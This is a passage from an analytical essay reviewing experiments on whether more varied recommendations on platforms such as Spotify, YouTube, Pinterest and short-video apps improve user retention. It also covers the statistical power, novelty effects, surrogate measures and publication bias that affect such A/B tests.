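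The Spotify paper does contain a randomised experiment, which assigned 540,000 users of the free plan to three ways of ranking songs for one week. It covered seven playlists, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The ranking cut a pool of over 400 songs to between 70 and 100, and people then heard songs from the top of the list in random order. One version put the most-streamed songs first, and another put first the songs closest to the centre of the user's taste. The third used a neural network trained to predict whether the user would play a song to the end.

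| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance compared with popularity:** streams | +10.0% | +25.7% |
| Skips | +4.7% | +2.9% |
| **Neural network compared with relevance:** streams | +1.8% | +1.3% |
| Skips | +0.9% | −9.8% |

Matching songs to taste raised streams for everyone, and more than twice as much for specialists. This makes sense because the centre of a specialist's taste describes what they like well. For someone who likes Slayer, Enya and Miles Davis, there may be nothing at the centre that they want to hear.

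Anderson and colleagues changed how songs were ranked, and sorted people into generalists and specialists by their past listening. They did not deliberately make anyone's listening more or less varied, and they measured streams and skips for a week, not retention. The result is consistent with the sceptics' view that relevance works in the short run, but it does not show why generalists stay. The researchers say they did not test variety directly because a varied selection can be anything from well curated to completely random, and a simple experiment might test the wrong kind.

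The Twitter trial best shows how the correlation can mislead, because Su and colleagues also looked for the correlation among the same kind of people. In observational data, newcomers who followed all 20 suggested accounts were more likely to stay if their networks were more varied. When the researchers set the variety at random, they detected no difference in retention, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest one.

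The correlation had already shrunk when Su and colleagues looked only at newcomers who could have built either a narrow or a varied network. Newcomers without that choice stayed more often, so the two groups differed in more than variety. No one seems to have done the equivalent check on Spotify's data by comparing only people who were offered both narrow and varied music in their first weeks.

Later experiments on music and news have changed the variety of recommendations but haven't measured the effect on churn. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) sent 110 people in Southern Europe varied recommendations of electronic music every day for 12 weeks. Few of them knew or liked the genre. By the end they were more open to it, and the researchers think specific levels of variety may have lasting effects on attitudes. So tastes can change, despite the stability at Spotify. But becoming more open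 to a genre doesn't show that someone would renew a subscription, and these people had signed up for a study.

Sonoda, Toriumi and Nakajima (2024), in *User Experiments on the Effect of the Diversity of Consumption*, recruited readers of the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei's online edition and tested a recommender that picks articles as far apart in meaning as possible. It reliably made the list more varied, but it made the articles people clicked on more varied only when the system first picked out candidates they were likely to click. This makes the Spotify correlation hard to test, because experimenters control the list but the correlation concerns what people listen to. In the podcast experiment, too, most of the change in what people streamed faded soon after the special list disappeared.

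One randomised trial, at a video-on-demand service, did raise both exploration and retention. *When Less Is More* compared releasing all episodes of a show at once with releasing them gradually. People in the gradual group explored more of the catalogue and were 48% more likely to continue using the platform. This doesn't show that exploring kept them, because the trial varied the release schedule. Waiting for next week's episode could have given people both a reason to stay and time to watch other shows.

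An experiment could settle the question for music by giving a random half of listeners more varied recommendations, checking that their listening became more varied, and counting how many in each half remained a year later. In the Spotify data, heavy listeners' scores run from roughly 0.4 to 1, and churn differs by 10 points between the extremes. If that relationship were linear and entirely causal, recommendations that lowered the average score by 0.06 would cut yearly churn among heavy listeners by about one point. If it were entirely due to selection, churn would not change.

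## How much variety, and of what kind

Researchers who want to test more varied recommendations on half of a service's users have to decide how much variety to add and what kind. A platform can widen a feed slightly or drastically, with things the person already likes, things they have never tried, or a random assortment. If those changes have different effects, "variety raises retention" is too vague to be true or false. The most useful evidence comes from YouTube, where researchers ran one diversification method at several strengths and tracked how many people came back each day.

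### How YouTube's method fills a page

Pinterest's determinantal point process works from how similar two items are. The method in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, intent diversification, works from the reasons a person may have for visiting. The main test used two such intents. Someone with an exploration intent wants a video from a channel they have never watched, and someone with a familiarity intent wants one from a channel they know. The system fills the home page from the top down:

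1. A small model estimates the chance that the person has each intent on this visit, using signals such as the time of day, how long the session has lasted and how much of each video the person usually watches.
2. The system scores every candidate video and puts the best one in the first slot.
3. It assumes that the person didn't want that video, and lowers its estimate of the intent the video matched.
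4. It rescores the remaining videos with the new estimates, fills the next slot, and carries on until the page is full.

The score of video $j$ is

$$s_j \times \Big(\sum_v \Pr(v)\,Q(j \mid v)\Big)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_j$ is the quality score from the rest of the recommender, and $\Pr(v)$ is the current estimate of the probability that the person has intent $v$. $Q(j \mid v)$ is the probability that someone with that intent enjoys video $j$, which is zero when the video doesn't match the intent. $\gamma$ controls how strongly the bracket affects the score. When $\gamma$ is zero, the bracket always equals 1 and only quality counts.

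The third step is Bayes' rule, with the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of topics A and B. Suppose the chance that someone is exploring is 0.6, the chance that they want something familiar is 0.4, and a matching video pleases them half the time. If the first slot goes to a video from a new channel, the chance of a rejection is 0.7, and after a rejection the estimates become

$$\Pr(\text{exploring}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.7} = 0.43, \qquad \Pr(\text{familiar}) = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.7} = 0.57$$

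A familiar video is now more likely to please than a second exploration video (29% against 21%), so it gets the slot if their quality scores are equal. If the person rejects that one too, the estimates return to 0.6 and 0.4, and the page keeps alternating between the two kinds.

With these numbers, each assumed rejection halves the odds of the intent in question. If someone is 90% likely to be exploring, the odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then 0.56, so their page would open with four videos from new channels before the first familiar one. The method therefore mixes a page most when the person's intent is least certain.

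The rule printed in the paper changes only the estimate for the intent that the rejected video matched, and leaves the other at 0.4. The two estimates would then add up to 0.83, and the rule would still slightly favor a second exploration video. This looks like a mistake in the write-up, since the researchers say they want to make the next video less likely to match the same intent.

In a live test against YouTube's existing system, daily active users rose by 0.05% and the company's main measure of enjoyment rose by 0.09%. That measure combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality. The researchers don't give the test's exact length, saying only that it was long by the company's standards. Over the test, people also watched videos from a growing number of topics and went back more often to channels they had just discovered. The comparison group's feed already spaced out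 similar videos and gave a bonus for exploration, so the gains came on top of those features.

The team also tried treating each channel as an intent, and daily users again rose by 0.05%. Another experiment used video length, which can vary a page independently of topic. When the team predicted whether someone wanted a long or a short video, enjoyment rose by 0.06% and viewing from the home page by 0.59%.

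### Turning up the strength

The researchers then varied γ from 0.005 to 0.04. As it rose, people watched videos from more topics and engaged more with new channels, while the average relevance of the page, as predicted by a separate model, fell. These trends held across the range, but the number of daily active users rose only until γ reached about 0.02, the strength used in the main test, and then fell.

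Even the strongest of these settings changes scores only slightly. In the example above, the familiar video is a third more likely to please than a second exploration video. At γ = 0.02, that advantage multiplies its score by (4/3)^0.02, an increase of about 0.6%, so it gets the slot only if its quality score is less than 0.6% below the exploration video's. At γ = 0.04, the margin is 1.2%. A change that small can still reorder much of a page if the quality scores on it are close together.

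One way to get such a curve is for variety to help at every strength while the loss of relevance grows faster. In this invented example, the figures are changes in daily users:

| Strength | Gain from variety | Loss from lower relevance | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.05% | −0.0125% | +0.0375% |
| 0.02 | +0.10% | −0.05% | +0.05% |
| 0.04 | +0.20% | −0.20% | 0 |

The observed peak could also arise if variety itself stopped helping beyond some point. Raising γ changes variety and relevance together, so the test can't separate these explanations. It does contradict the rule that more variety means more retention, because people watched a wider range of topics at γ = 0.04 than at 0.02, but the gain in daily users was smaller.

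The curve also helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. A platform with a narrow feed would gain from adding variety, one near its peak would see little change, and one past its peak would gain from removing some. But researchers could use the same reasoning to explain away any result after the fact. They can credibly say that a feed was already varied enough only if the platform tested several levels of variety and found the peak.

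I wouldn't put much weight on the exact location of YouTube's peak. The whole gain was 0.05%, so the differences between neighbouring strengths must be even smaller, and the researchers stress how hard it is to change the number of daily users by a detectable amount. If they chose 0.02 because it did best in the same data, the 0.05% is probably somewhat too high, since the best of several noisy results tends to be ahead partly by luck.

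Other tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare a new method with no method, or one version with another, and don't show how retention changes with the amount of diversity. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019), noted that nobody knew how much diversity was best. The researchers built simulations in which engagement rose steadily with the entropy of the list, and others in which it peaked at a moderate level. Their recommender could adapt to either pattern, but they had assumed both patterns, not measured them.

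Li and colleagues found a similar hump in real behaviour, using a month of records from about 66,000 users of a short-video app. They split each person's stream into runs of ten videos, counted the categories in each run, and compared runs with about the same predicted relevance. People sometimes watched for less time when a run was extremely repetitive or extremely varied. The runs were not randomly assigned, so people who get very repetitive feeds may differ from the rest in other ways.

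In Google's exploration study, strengthening the entropy bonus mainly made recommendations worse. Chen and colleagues tested the bonus on past logs at strengths up to α = 10, twenty times the highest setting they tried on live users. Topic diversity rose from 0.784 without the bonus to 0.909, but serendipity, the share of welcome surprises, fell from 0.037 to 0.021, and accuracy fell by more than half.

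### Feeds with the same score

Suppose a viewer watches cycling 70% of the time and cooking 30%, and the page has ten slots. Seven go to cycling in each of these versions:

- Three cooking videos cover an interest the viewer already has.
- Three woodworking videos may introduce a new interest.
- One video each on opera, tax law and fishing, drawn at random, adds dissimilarity and nothing else.

Chen and colleagues' diversity measure is the share of pairs of videos that come from different topics. A page of ten videos has 45 pairs. The cooking page and the woodworking page each have 21 pairs from different topics, so both score 0.47. The random page has 24 and scores 0.53, which makes it the most diverse by this measure, although most viewers would probably like it least.

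Diversity can be defined as a property of the recommended list, so a platform can compute it without knowing anything about the viewer. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, Li and Tuzhilin (2026) distinguish it from qualities that depend on both the item and the person. They define an item as novel if it is unfamiliar to the person, and serendipitous if it is unexpected but relevant. They say it arouses curiosity if the person can perceive a gap in what they know.

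Li and Tuzhilin point out that the distance between an item and someone's taste can be misleading. For example, two videos might be equally far from a cyclist's overall taste, one about welding bike frames and the other about a subject the cyclist has never come across. A measure based on distance alone gives both the same score. But in their theory, a cyclist who has watched dozens of repair videos would be curious only about the welding video, because people have to know something about a subject to notice what they are missing. In the theory, curiosity rises and then falls with distance, and the peak moves with what the person knows and has recently watched. If the theory is right, the best amount of variety differs from item to item and changes from day to day.

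Li and Tuzhilin built a recommender on this measure and tested it on a large Asian video platform with 516,201 users. Clicks rose by 2.75 per hundred recommendations, and time spent rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. The average video lasts about three minutes, so the extra clicks would add only about 0.08 minutes per recommendation even if people watched every additional video to the end. People must also have watched more of each video or chosen longer ones. The test did not measure retention. It compared the new system with the platform's existing one, and they compared the new one with other diversification methods only on past data.

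### Which kind the successful tests used

Most of the live tests that found a gain added items that were new to the person but likely to suit them, as in Google's surprise bonus and the personas test by Wang and colleagues.

In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted videos into broad topics, each divided into narrower ones, and counted a suggestion as serendipitous if it came from a different narrow topic within the same broad one. After a review of a road bike, a film about bike touring would count, but another road-bike review or an opera clip would not. On a short-video platform with billions of users, people had been more satisfied with such suggestions than with ones from the same narrow topic. The researchers trained a language model on the best examples and added its suggestions to the existing feed. In a test of over 30 days, the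 number of people who spent more than ten minutes a day on the platform rose significantly.

*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes how Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, used a language model to guess up to 16 new interests per person from a month of searches. In a test on 10% of its users, two measures of novelty rose by more than 4%, while measures of clicks and engagement rose by only 0.07% to 0.3%.

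A recommender can also discover an interest that a person already had. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a randomised campaign on a short-video app that was meant to encourage people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers conclude that many users liked celebrity content that the system had rarely shown them, and that the boost produced enough responses for the system to learn this. Afterwards it recommended more such content.

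The app's campaign boosted a single category and was not designed to make feeds more varied. The gain seems to have come from finding one neglected interest, which a broad mix of topics might or might not have uncovered. The campaign also kept people up later, which makes its success awkward.

Undirected variety has done worse. The entropy bonus brought no significant gain in enjoyment, and in the small *WatchLens* trial an even mix of five fixed categories held people's attention for less time than more of the same. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a ten-day test at pass Culture, the French service for young people, with over 130,000 users in each of three groups. One version of their set-scoring method took account of how well each item suited the person, while the other gave every item the same quality score and so considered only the differences between items. The second version raised their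 measure of diversity by 14.6%, against 12.1% for the first, and they describe the outcome as a trade-off between relevance and diversity.

Pinterest's determinantal point process and YouTube's earlier one are exceptions to this pattern. Both rely on how dissimilar items are, and both increased use. But they weigh dissimilarity against relevance, so an irrelevant item isn't recommended just for being different.

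Some attempts to introduce new interests also brought no visible gain. Li and colleagues tested two on their short-video platform. The first expanded the list of candidate videos with popular ones from categories that had drawn promising responses. The second occasionally lowered the scores for one of a person's favourite categories and raised them for a new category the person seemed likely to watch. The range of categories people saw widened by 1.27% and 0.77%, while average time on the platform fell by 0.03% and 0.02%. These short tests could have missed later benefits, including any gain from having more items that the system can recommend well.

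It is also unclear what should count as a new interest. When Chen and colleagues rewarded new content providers instead of new topics, their main measure didn't change, yet the YouTube method, which defines exploration by new channels, brought people back. Perhaps this is because the 2021 bonus encouraged unfamiliar providers for everyone, whereas YouTube's method offers unfamiliar channels mainly to people who seem to want them. Nobody has tested the two side by side.

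The evidence for relevant novelty also comes from fewer independent teams than there are papers. Minmin Chen and Ed Chi of Google both co-wrote the 2021 study, the YouTube intent test, the personas test and the serendipity test.

### Who gains from exploring

The YouTube researchers sorted home pages by the predicted chance that the person wanted to explore. As that chance rose, the new method showed more videos from unfamiliar channels relative to the old system, and people watched more of them. Near the 80th percentile, both systems showed about the same number, but people watched 4% more of them with the new method. Because the trend rose steadily, the roughly four in five pages below that point must have shown fewer of these videos than before.

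So the method mostly moved unfamiliar videos to the visits where people wanted them, which a sceptic could fairly call better matching. The breakdown also covers views and clicks but not retention, so it doesn't show whether the explorers came back more.

A person's urge to explore changed a good deal over the day, but their daily average was fairly stable. People were more likely to explore late in a long session, perhaps because they had caught up with the channels they follow. They were less likely to explore if they usually finish the videos they start. Setting the same level of variety for everyone therefore gives some people too much and others too little.

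Experiments differ on whether active or casual users respond more. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a method used on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, that brings back items that scored well over the past 30 days but never appeared on screen. Its measure of how often people discovered new categories rose by 8.91 percentage points among the most active users and barely changed among the least active (−0.03 points). In Google's personas test, most of the extra watch time came from casual users.

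The source of the new items may explain the contrast. Taobao's method needs a stock of high-scoring items that a person hasn't seen, and people who rarely visit build up very little. A language model can infer a related interest from a handful of videos. Low activity also doesn't mean narrow taste. In the Spotify playlist test, specialists gained the most from songs close to what they already liked.

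Age made a large difference in Li and Tuzhilin's test. The gain in clicks per hundred recommendations was 11.5 larger for people under 30, and 13.8 smaller for people over 60, than for users who hadn't given their age. The average gain was only 2.75, so unless most of the sample was over 60, the system must have reduced clicks in that group. Li and Tuzhilin accept that the system can backfire for people who prefer familiar content.

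A platform could also let people choose how much variety they see. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes an experimental recommender with a switch for a more varied ranking. Over 53 days, the click-through rate with the standard ranking stayed between 65% and 67%. With the varied ranking it started at 62% and fell slightly, with no sign of the later recovery we would expect if variety increased clicks over time. The two rates may not be comparable if people used the switch when they were in the mood to browse. The researchers suggest offering variety as an option instead of imposing it, which fits the MovieLens result, where people with narrow taste logged in most often when they had a slider.

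## Can an experiment detect an effect on retention?

When a test of a more varied feed shows no change in how many people come back, sceptics take it as evidence that variety doesn't keep users, while advocates say the test could not have detected a gain. Simple arithmetic can often show which interpretation fits a given test. Large platforms report tiny gains, such as YouTube's 0.05% rise in daily active users, and detecting a change that small takes more users than most companies have.

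### How many people a test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone opens the app on a given day, a common rule of thumb puts the number of users per group at

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of users active on a given day, and $d$ is the difference in that share that the test should be able to detect. The 16 follows from the convention that a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$.

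Suppose 60% of users are active on a given day. A 0.05% rise would take that share to 60.03%, so $d$ is 0.0003, and the test needs 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.0003², or about 43 million users in each group. A service that people open less often needs larger groups to detect the same rise, with 256 million users in each if 20% are active on a given day.

Because the formula squares $d$, larger effects need far fewer people. Detecting a 1% rise in daily users, again from 60%, takes about 107,000 people per group, so the advocates' reply works only for small effects. Suppose more varied recommendations cut yearly churn among Spotify's heavy listeners by one percentage point. A modest shift in listening would have roughly that effect if the correlation between diverse listening and churn were entirely causal. If a fifth of those listeners leave each year, about 26,000 per group would be enough to detect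 it.

Companies also need fewer users if they measure each one more precisely. Averaging a person's activity over many days reduces the effect of chance events, such as a day spent travelling. Adjusting for past behaviour removes differences that existed before the test, because someone who opened the app daily in May will probably do so in June whichever feed they get. If the correlation between past and present activity is $r$, the adjustment cuts the required number of users by a fraction $r^2$. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two days of a person's activity, and 0.9 between the month before the test and the month of the test.

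| How the test measures activity | Users per group to detect a 0.05% rise |
|---|---|
| One day | 43 million |
| Average over 28 days | 22 million |
| Average over 28 days, adjusted for the month before | 4 million |

Adjusting for past behaviour doesn't help with new users, who have none and are the people most likely to leave. Each extra day of testing also helps less than the last, because extra days average out chance variation but not differences in people's habits. In this example, even an endless test without the adjustment would only halve the 43 million.

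At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, running a test for longer made the estimate of sessions per user barely more precise. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that the test gained users each day, but the gap between heavy and light users also grew, and over 31 days the two effects nearly cancelled out. For measures like this, the only way to gain precision is to include more users per day.

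With one million users per group and one day of measurement, a real 0.05% gain would reach statistical significance only about 7% of the time. The margin of error would be about ±0.23%, so a flat result would be compatible with no effect, YouTube's gain, or a loss of the same size. A null result is good evidence against a meaningful effect only if its margin of error is narrower than the smallest gain that would matter to the platform.

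The Twitter trial of varied networks, with its wide margin of error, was well short of the required size. Pinterest's test in *Save, Revisit, Retain* came close, with 12 million users per group, and detected a 0.10% rise in active users, significant at the 5% level. In that test, the engineers trained the recommender to predict which Pins people would save and later return to, a change unrelated to variety.

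### What the first weeks can hide

Even a large test can mislead if it ends early. On the first day of a 21-day test of a change that does nothing, the measured effect has a 67% chance of lying outside the final margin of error. As data accumulate, the estimate moves back towards zero, which looks like a trend. Kohavi and colleagues show a test in which both groups used the same version of the product, yet the result started well below zero and rose for four days, as if users were slowly warming to a new feature.

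Advocates of variety expect this pattern, an early loss followed by a recovery. Users do adjust to changes. In a novelty effect, they try something new and then lose interest, while in a primacy effect they need time to get used to a change. But Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which either effect turned a significant result into a significant result in the opposite direction. More often, significant effects grew in the direction they had started.

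Pinterest's reversal by the second week is therefore unusual, although people use a search engine differently from a feed and are less likely to tire of it. Kohavi and colleagues advise against extending tests whose results are significantly negative after a couple of weeks. A company that followed this advice and judged by clicks would stop testing any feed that reduced clicks but kept users for longer.

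Some effects take months because people learn slowly. Google studied this with search ads, where users who see many poor ads gradually stop looking at them. Simply watching the gap between two groups for months doesn't work well, because seasons and other changes to the system move the gap by more than the learning does. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways around this:

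- After the test, both groups get the same version. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned during the test.
- During the test, a further group gets the new version for one day only, with different people chosen each day. On any day these people see the same version as the long-term group, so a difference in behaviour reflects the long-term group's longer exposure.

Hohnhold and colleagues usually ran their studies for about three months. Users' willingness to click on ads changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. A short test would have favoured more ads, but Google cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this was good for both users and the business.

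If effects on daily active users follow a similar curve and reach half their final size in about a month, as the experts at the 2026 workshop estimated, a test would measure 28% of the effect after two weeks and 88% after three months. A gain that will eventually be 0.05% would be only 0.014% on day 14, and detecting it that day would take 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

In the MovieLens and Spotify podcast tests, researchers also kept observing people after the special version ended, but the results of this method are harder to interpret for recommenders than for ads. After months of different feeds, the system has different data on the two groups, so the same algorithm will still recommend different items to them.

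If a company reuses the same groups of users for its next test, lingering effects may also make the groups differ before that test begins. At Bing, the effect of one 47-day experiment took about three weeks to fade, and users who had experienced a bad bug had not fully recovered after three months.

### When more activity is bad news

Bing also had a large, clear early result that would have misled a company judging only by queries and revenue. A bug gave some users very poor search results. Their queries rose by more than 10% and the revenue from them by more than 30%, because they had to search again and the ads looked better next to bad results.

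Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem by splitting queries per month into three factors: users, sessions per user, and queries per session. The design of the test fixes the number of users, and more queries per session may mean that people can't find what they want. Only a rise in sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. Similarly, extra scrolling or clicking on a varied feed could mean that people are enjoying it or that they are looking for something worth watching.

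Averages per user can also mislead because churn changes which users are counted. Suppose a service has 50 heavy users who click ten times a day and 50 light users who click twice, an average of 6 clicks. If 20 of the light users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 7, while total clicks fall from 600 to 560. The remedy is to divide by everyone who was in the group at the start and count those who left as zero.

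That remedy doesn't remove a subtler problem. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, works out a theoretical model in which both recommendation quality and churn improve in a test, and yet the service ends up with fewer users. New people join at a steady rate, and in each period the chance that someone leaves is

$$(1-q)(1-e)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the recommendations for that person, and $e$ is their loyalty for reasons the platform can't observe, such as personality or job. Half of the newcomers get good recommendations ($q$ = 0.75) and half get poor ones ($q$ = 0.25). In each half, equal numbers of people have high and low loyalty. A new algorithm then raises quality to 0.44 for the people who had poor recommendations and lowers it to 0.70 for those who had good ones.

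| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, in the test | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Users, old algorithm = 100 | 100 | – | 96.5 |

The benefit arrives quickly because poorly served users come and go fast, so their number soon reaches its new level. Loyal, well-served users now stay for 13.5 periods on average instead of 16, but that harm takes many periods to show. In Ma's simulation, the number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, or seven months if a period is a month.

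A new algorithm can also raise both average quality and churn within the test itself. Suppose that 80% of the well-served newcomers have low loyalty and 80% of the poorly served ones have high loyalty. If the algorithm raises quality for poorly served people to 0.50 and lowers it for the others to 0.63, average quality rises from 0.56 to 0.58, but the share who leave each period rises from 16.5% to 17.8%. This happens because quality improves mostly for loyal people, who would have stayed anyway, and falls mostly for people who were already likely to leave.

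Ma presents no data, and the long-run trap arises only if the percentage improvement for the poorly served group is more than nine times the percentage loss for the well-served group. The model also assumes that the platform leaves the algorithm unchanged long enough for its user base to settle, which many platforms never do. Still, adding variety often affects groups differently, as it did for users with narrow and broad tastes at MovieLens, so a platform should at least track each group's retention over time.

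### When the comparison group shares the benefit

An ordinary A/B test can also miss the benefit of exploration because the comparison group receives it too. Suppose a platform shows some users videos by unknown creators, which reduces their clicks by one per hundred. The system discovers a few excellent videos this way and recommends them to everyone, which adds three clicks per hundred in both groups. The exploring group ends at 102 clicks and the comparison group at 103. The test shows a loss, although the platform gained from exploring.

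A similar leak occurs in search engines, which rank items partly by how often earlier users clicked on them. *Measuring Service Level Learning Effects in Search via Query Randomized Experiments*, from Amazon, explains that the test group one user is assigned to can therefore change what many later users see.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2024) ran experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. They split the videos as well as the users so that discoveries in one group couldn't reach the other. In one group, 5% of users explore 5% of the videos. In the other, 5% of users see a separate 5% of the videos without exploration. The share of videos matches the share of users because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would barely change it.

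The exploring group's feed reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. The researchers then counted how many videos received a given number of positive responses after this help ended. Exploration raised the number of videos with more than 100 such responses within a week by 119%. Over three months, it raised the number with more than 10,000 by 48% and the number with more than 10 million by 54%. So exploration uncovered future hits as well as videos with small audiences.

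Su and colleagues tested the value of a larger pool to users by shrinking it. For four weeks, with 5% of traffic in each group, they hid a random share of all videos from each person in one group. The hidden videos stayed the same for a given person but differed between people, and the system searched harder to keep the number of candidates it ranked the same. The daily number of people who had a satisfying session, as predicted from satisfaction surveys, fell significantly, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss also increased roughly linearly with the share of videos hidden.

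This is some of the strongest evidence that exploration affects whether people return, and the platform is large enough for an experiment to detect small effects. However, the effect comes from a larger pool of videos that the system can recommend well, not from a more varied page. Both groups had the same ranking system and the same final step that spreads out similar videos. Hiding videos at random also removes some of a person's best matches, so sceptics can attribute the loss to lower relevance.

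The argument also combines two separate experiments. One showed that exploration enlarges the pool, and the other showed that shrinking the pool makes people less likely to return. Su and colleagues infer that enlarging it makes people more likely to return, but they note that the benefit may level off once the pool is big enough.

They tested the inference more directly with a ranking model that occasionally shows videos whose appeal is uncertain. The experiment ran for six weeks on 0.3% of traffic per group, with users split between groups in the ordinary way. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Part of that gain may come from the freshness of the videos, since the researchers say users of short video like fresh content.

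In another version of the test, Su and colleagues trained one model only on data from the exploring users and another only on data from the rest, then used both models in the same feed without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploring users' data, and its lead kept growing for three months. This supports the advocates' claim that ordinary tests understate the value of exploration.

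Other Google engineers have since used the split by users and videos, though not to measure retention. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) stopped showing new videos to people who seemed much less likely than average to enjoy them. The pool of videos fit to recommend grew by 10%, even though the system showed exploratory videos 20% less often.

### Predicting retention from quicker measures

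A platform that can't wait to measure retention can use a surrogate, a quicker measure that predicts it. The surrogate is reliable only if raising it also raises retention, and if the change under test affects retention mainly through the surrogate. People who save many songs may be more likely to stay, for example, but a bigger save button would raise saves without making anyone more likely to stay.

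Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for surrogates on a Google platform with billions of users. They followed 2 million people who rarely visited. Only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later, and in a longer sample the change typically took 14 weeks. The researchers measured several habits, including how varied each person's consumption was, how much of it was repeated and how quickly the person returned to the home page. They then trained a model to predict from the first four weeks who would become a frequent visitor.

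The model scored 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate models for groups of people who had consumed similar amounts at the start scored between 0.57 and 0.63, so some of the first model's predictive power probably came from how active people were. The entropy of a person's topics and the time between visits to the home page were among the best predictors in most groups.

Wang and colleagues then built entropy into the recommender's reward. When someone watched a video, the system multiplied the reward by $e^{5\Delta H}$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in the entropy of that person's last two weeks of viewing. If someone has watched nine cycling videos and one cooking video, a second cooking video raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.47, so its reward is multiplied by about 2.1. A tenth cycling video lowers the entropy slightly, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9. A recommendation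 that the person ignores gets no reward, which favours new topics that people like.

In a live test that directly tried to increase the variety of what people consumed, people enjoyed the platform more, and a proxy for long-term visits rose. Both gains grew during the test. But the researchers measured a proxy, not the five-month outcome, so we don't know whether more people became frequent visitors.

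Using variety itself as the surrogate is also a problem because the result depends on how variety is measured. People who became frequent visitors watched more topics, and their entropy rose, but the number of topics per item watched fell, and they spread their viewing less evenly over their topics. For example, someone who splits their time evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69. If they later spend half their time on one topic and a tenth on each of five others, their entropy rises to 1.50, but their viewing is less even. The share of topics that people kept returning to also rose, from 15% to 47%. A platform that optimized for evenness would have pushed people away from the viewing pattern of those who became frequent visitors.

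Entropy also tends to rise with the number of videos watched, so it can go up because people visit more. The link between entropy and visiting may reflect selection, as it may at Spotify. Wang and colleagues argue that a habit that predicts well across many resampled sets of users is more likely to be a cause. That check doesn't rule out selection, because keen users who both explore and return would turn up in every sample.

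Even a surrogate that works at first can fail when a platform pushes it too far. In YouTube's intent test, strengthening the setting kept widening the range of topics people watched, even past the point where the number of daily users peaked. A team that judged by topics alone would have chosen too strong a setting.

Newer methods combine several short-term measures. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) predicts long-term effects from short-term behaviour, facts about the user and which version the user received. Its method outperformed existing ones on two experiments at WeChat, each with over a million users. Such methods still need some long-running tests to check their predictions against what happened.

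### What companies publish

Companies mostly report the changes they launch, and they usually launch changes that did well in a test. This distorts the record most when tests are small. Suppose companies test 1,000 changes that make feeds more varied, of which 100 raise daily users by 0.05% and 900 have no effect. With a million users per group and a one-day measurement, about 6 of the 100 effective changes would show a significant gain, and so would about 22 of the other 900, by chance. If companies reported only the significant gains, nearly four in five reported gains would be false. The few real gains would also look at least four times as large as they are, because a smaller estimate would not be significant. With 43 million users per group, 80 real gains would be significant, alongside the 22 false ones.

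The assumption that most ideas fail is realistic. Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they targeted, and they cite an estimate that about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes. Netflix researchers sometimes repeated a test with a surprising result and found that the effect had disappeared.

Published field tests rarely contain enough detail to spot such cases. Almost none of the tests that Jannach and Jugovac reviewed included an analysis of the required sample size or detailed statistics. Some ran for only a few days, and many had between a few hundred and about a thousand users. The baseline ranged from another advanced recommender to a list of popular items or no recommendations at all, so a large gain may only mean that the baseline was weak. Companies also often withhold key numbers.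 For example, Wang and colleagues leave out how many days a week make someone a frequent visitor, citing business compliance.

Some platforms have the data for much longer comparisons. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes Facebook's holdout group, people who get none of the changes under test, so that the company can measure the changes' combined effect over a long period. A similar group with a fixed level of variety would answer much of the question of whether variety affects retention. Outsiders can't run such tests, but they can survey users about whether they regret their time on a platform, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes. These surveys would show whether returning users are glad they returned, which retention figures don't.

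Negative results tend to be reported only in passing. In a paragraph on related research in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, the Pinterest engineers mention that earlier attempts to make recommendations more diverse reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. They don't give the dates or lengths of those tests, or say whether people came back more or less often. Pinterest later found that removing its variety step cut time spent by over 2%. The feed may already have been close to its best level of variety, so that a change in either direction hurt, or the earlier tests may have ended before any benefit appeared.

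## Experiments on reply suggestions and chatbots

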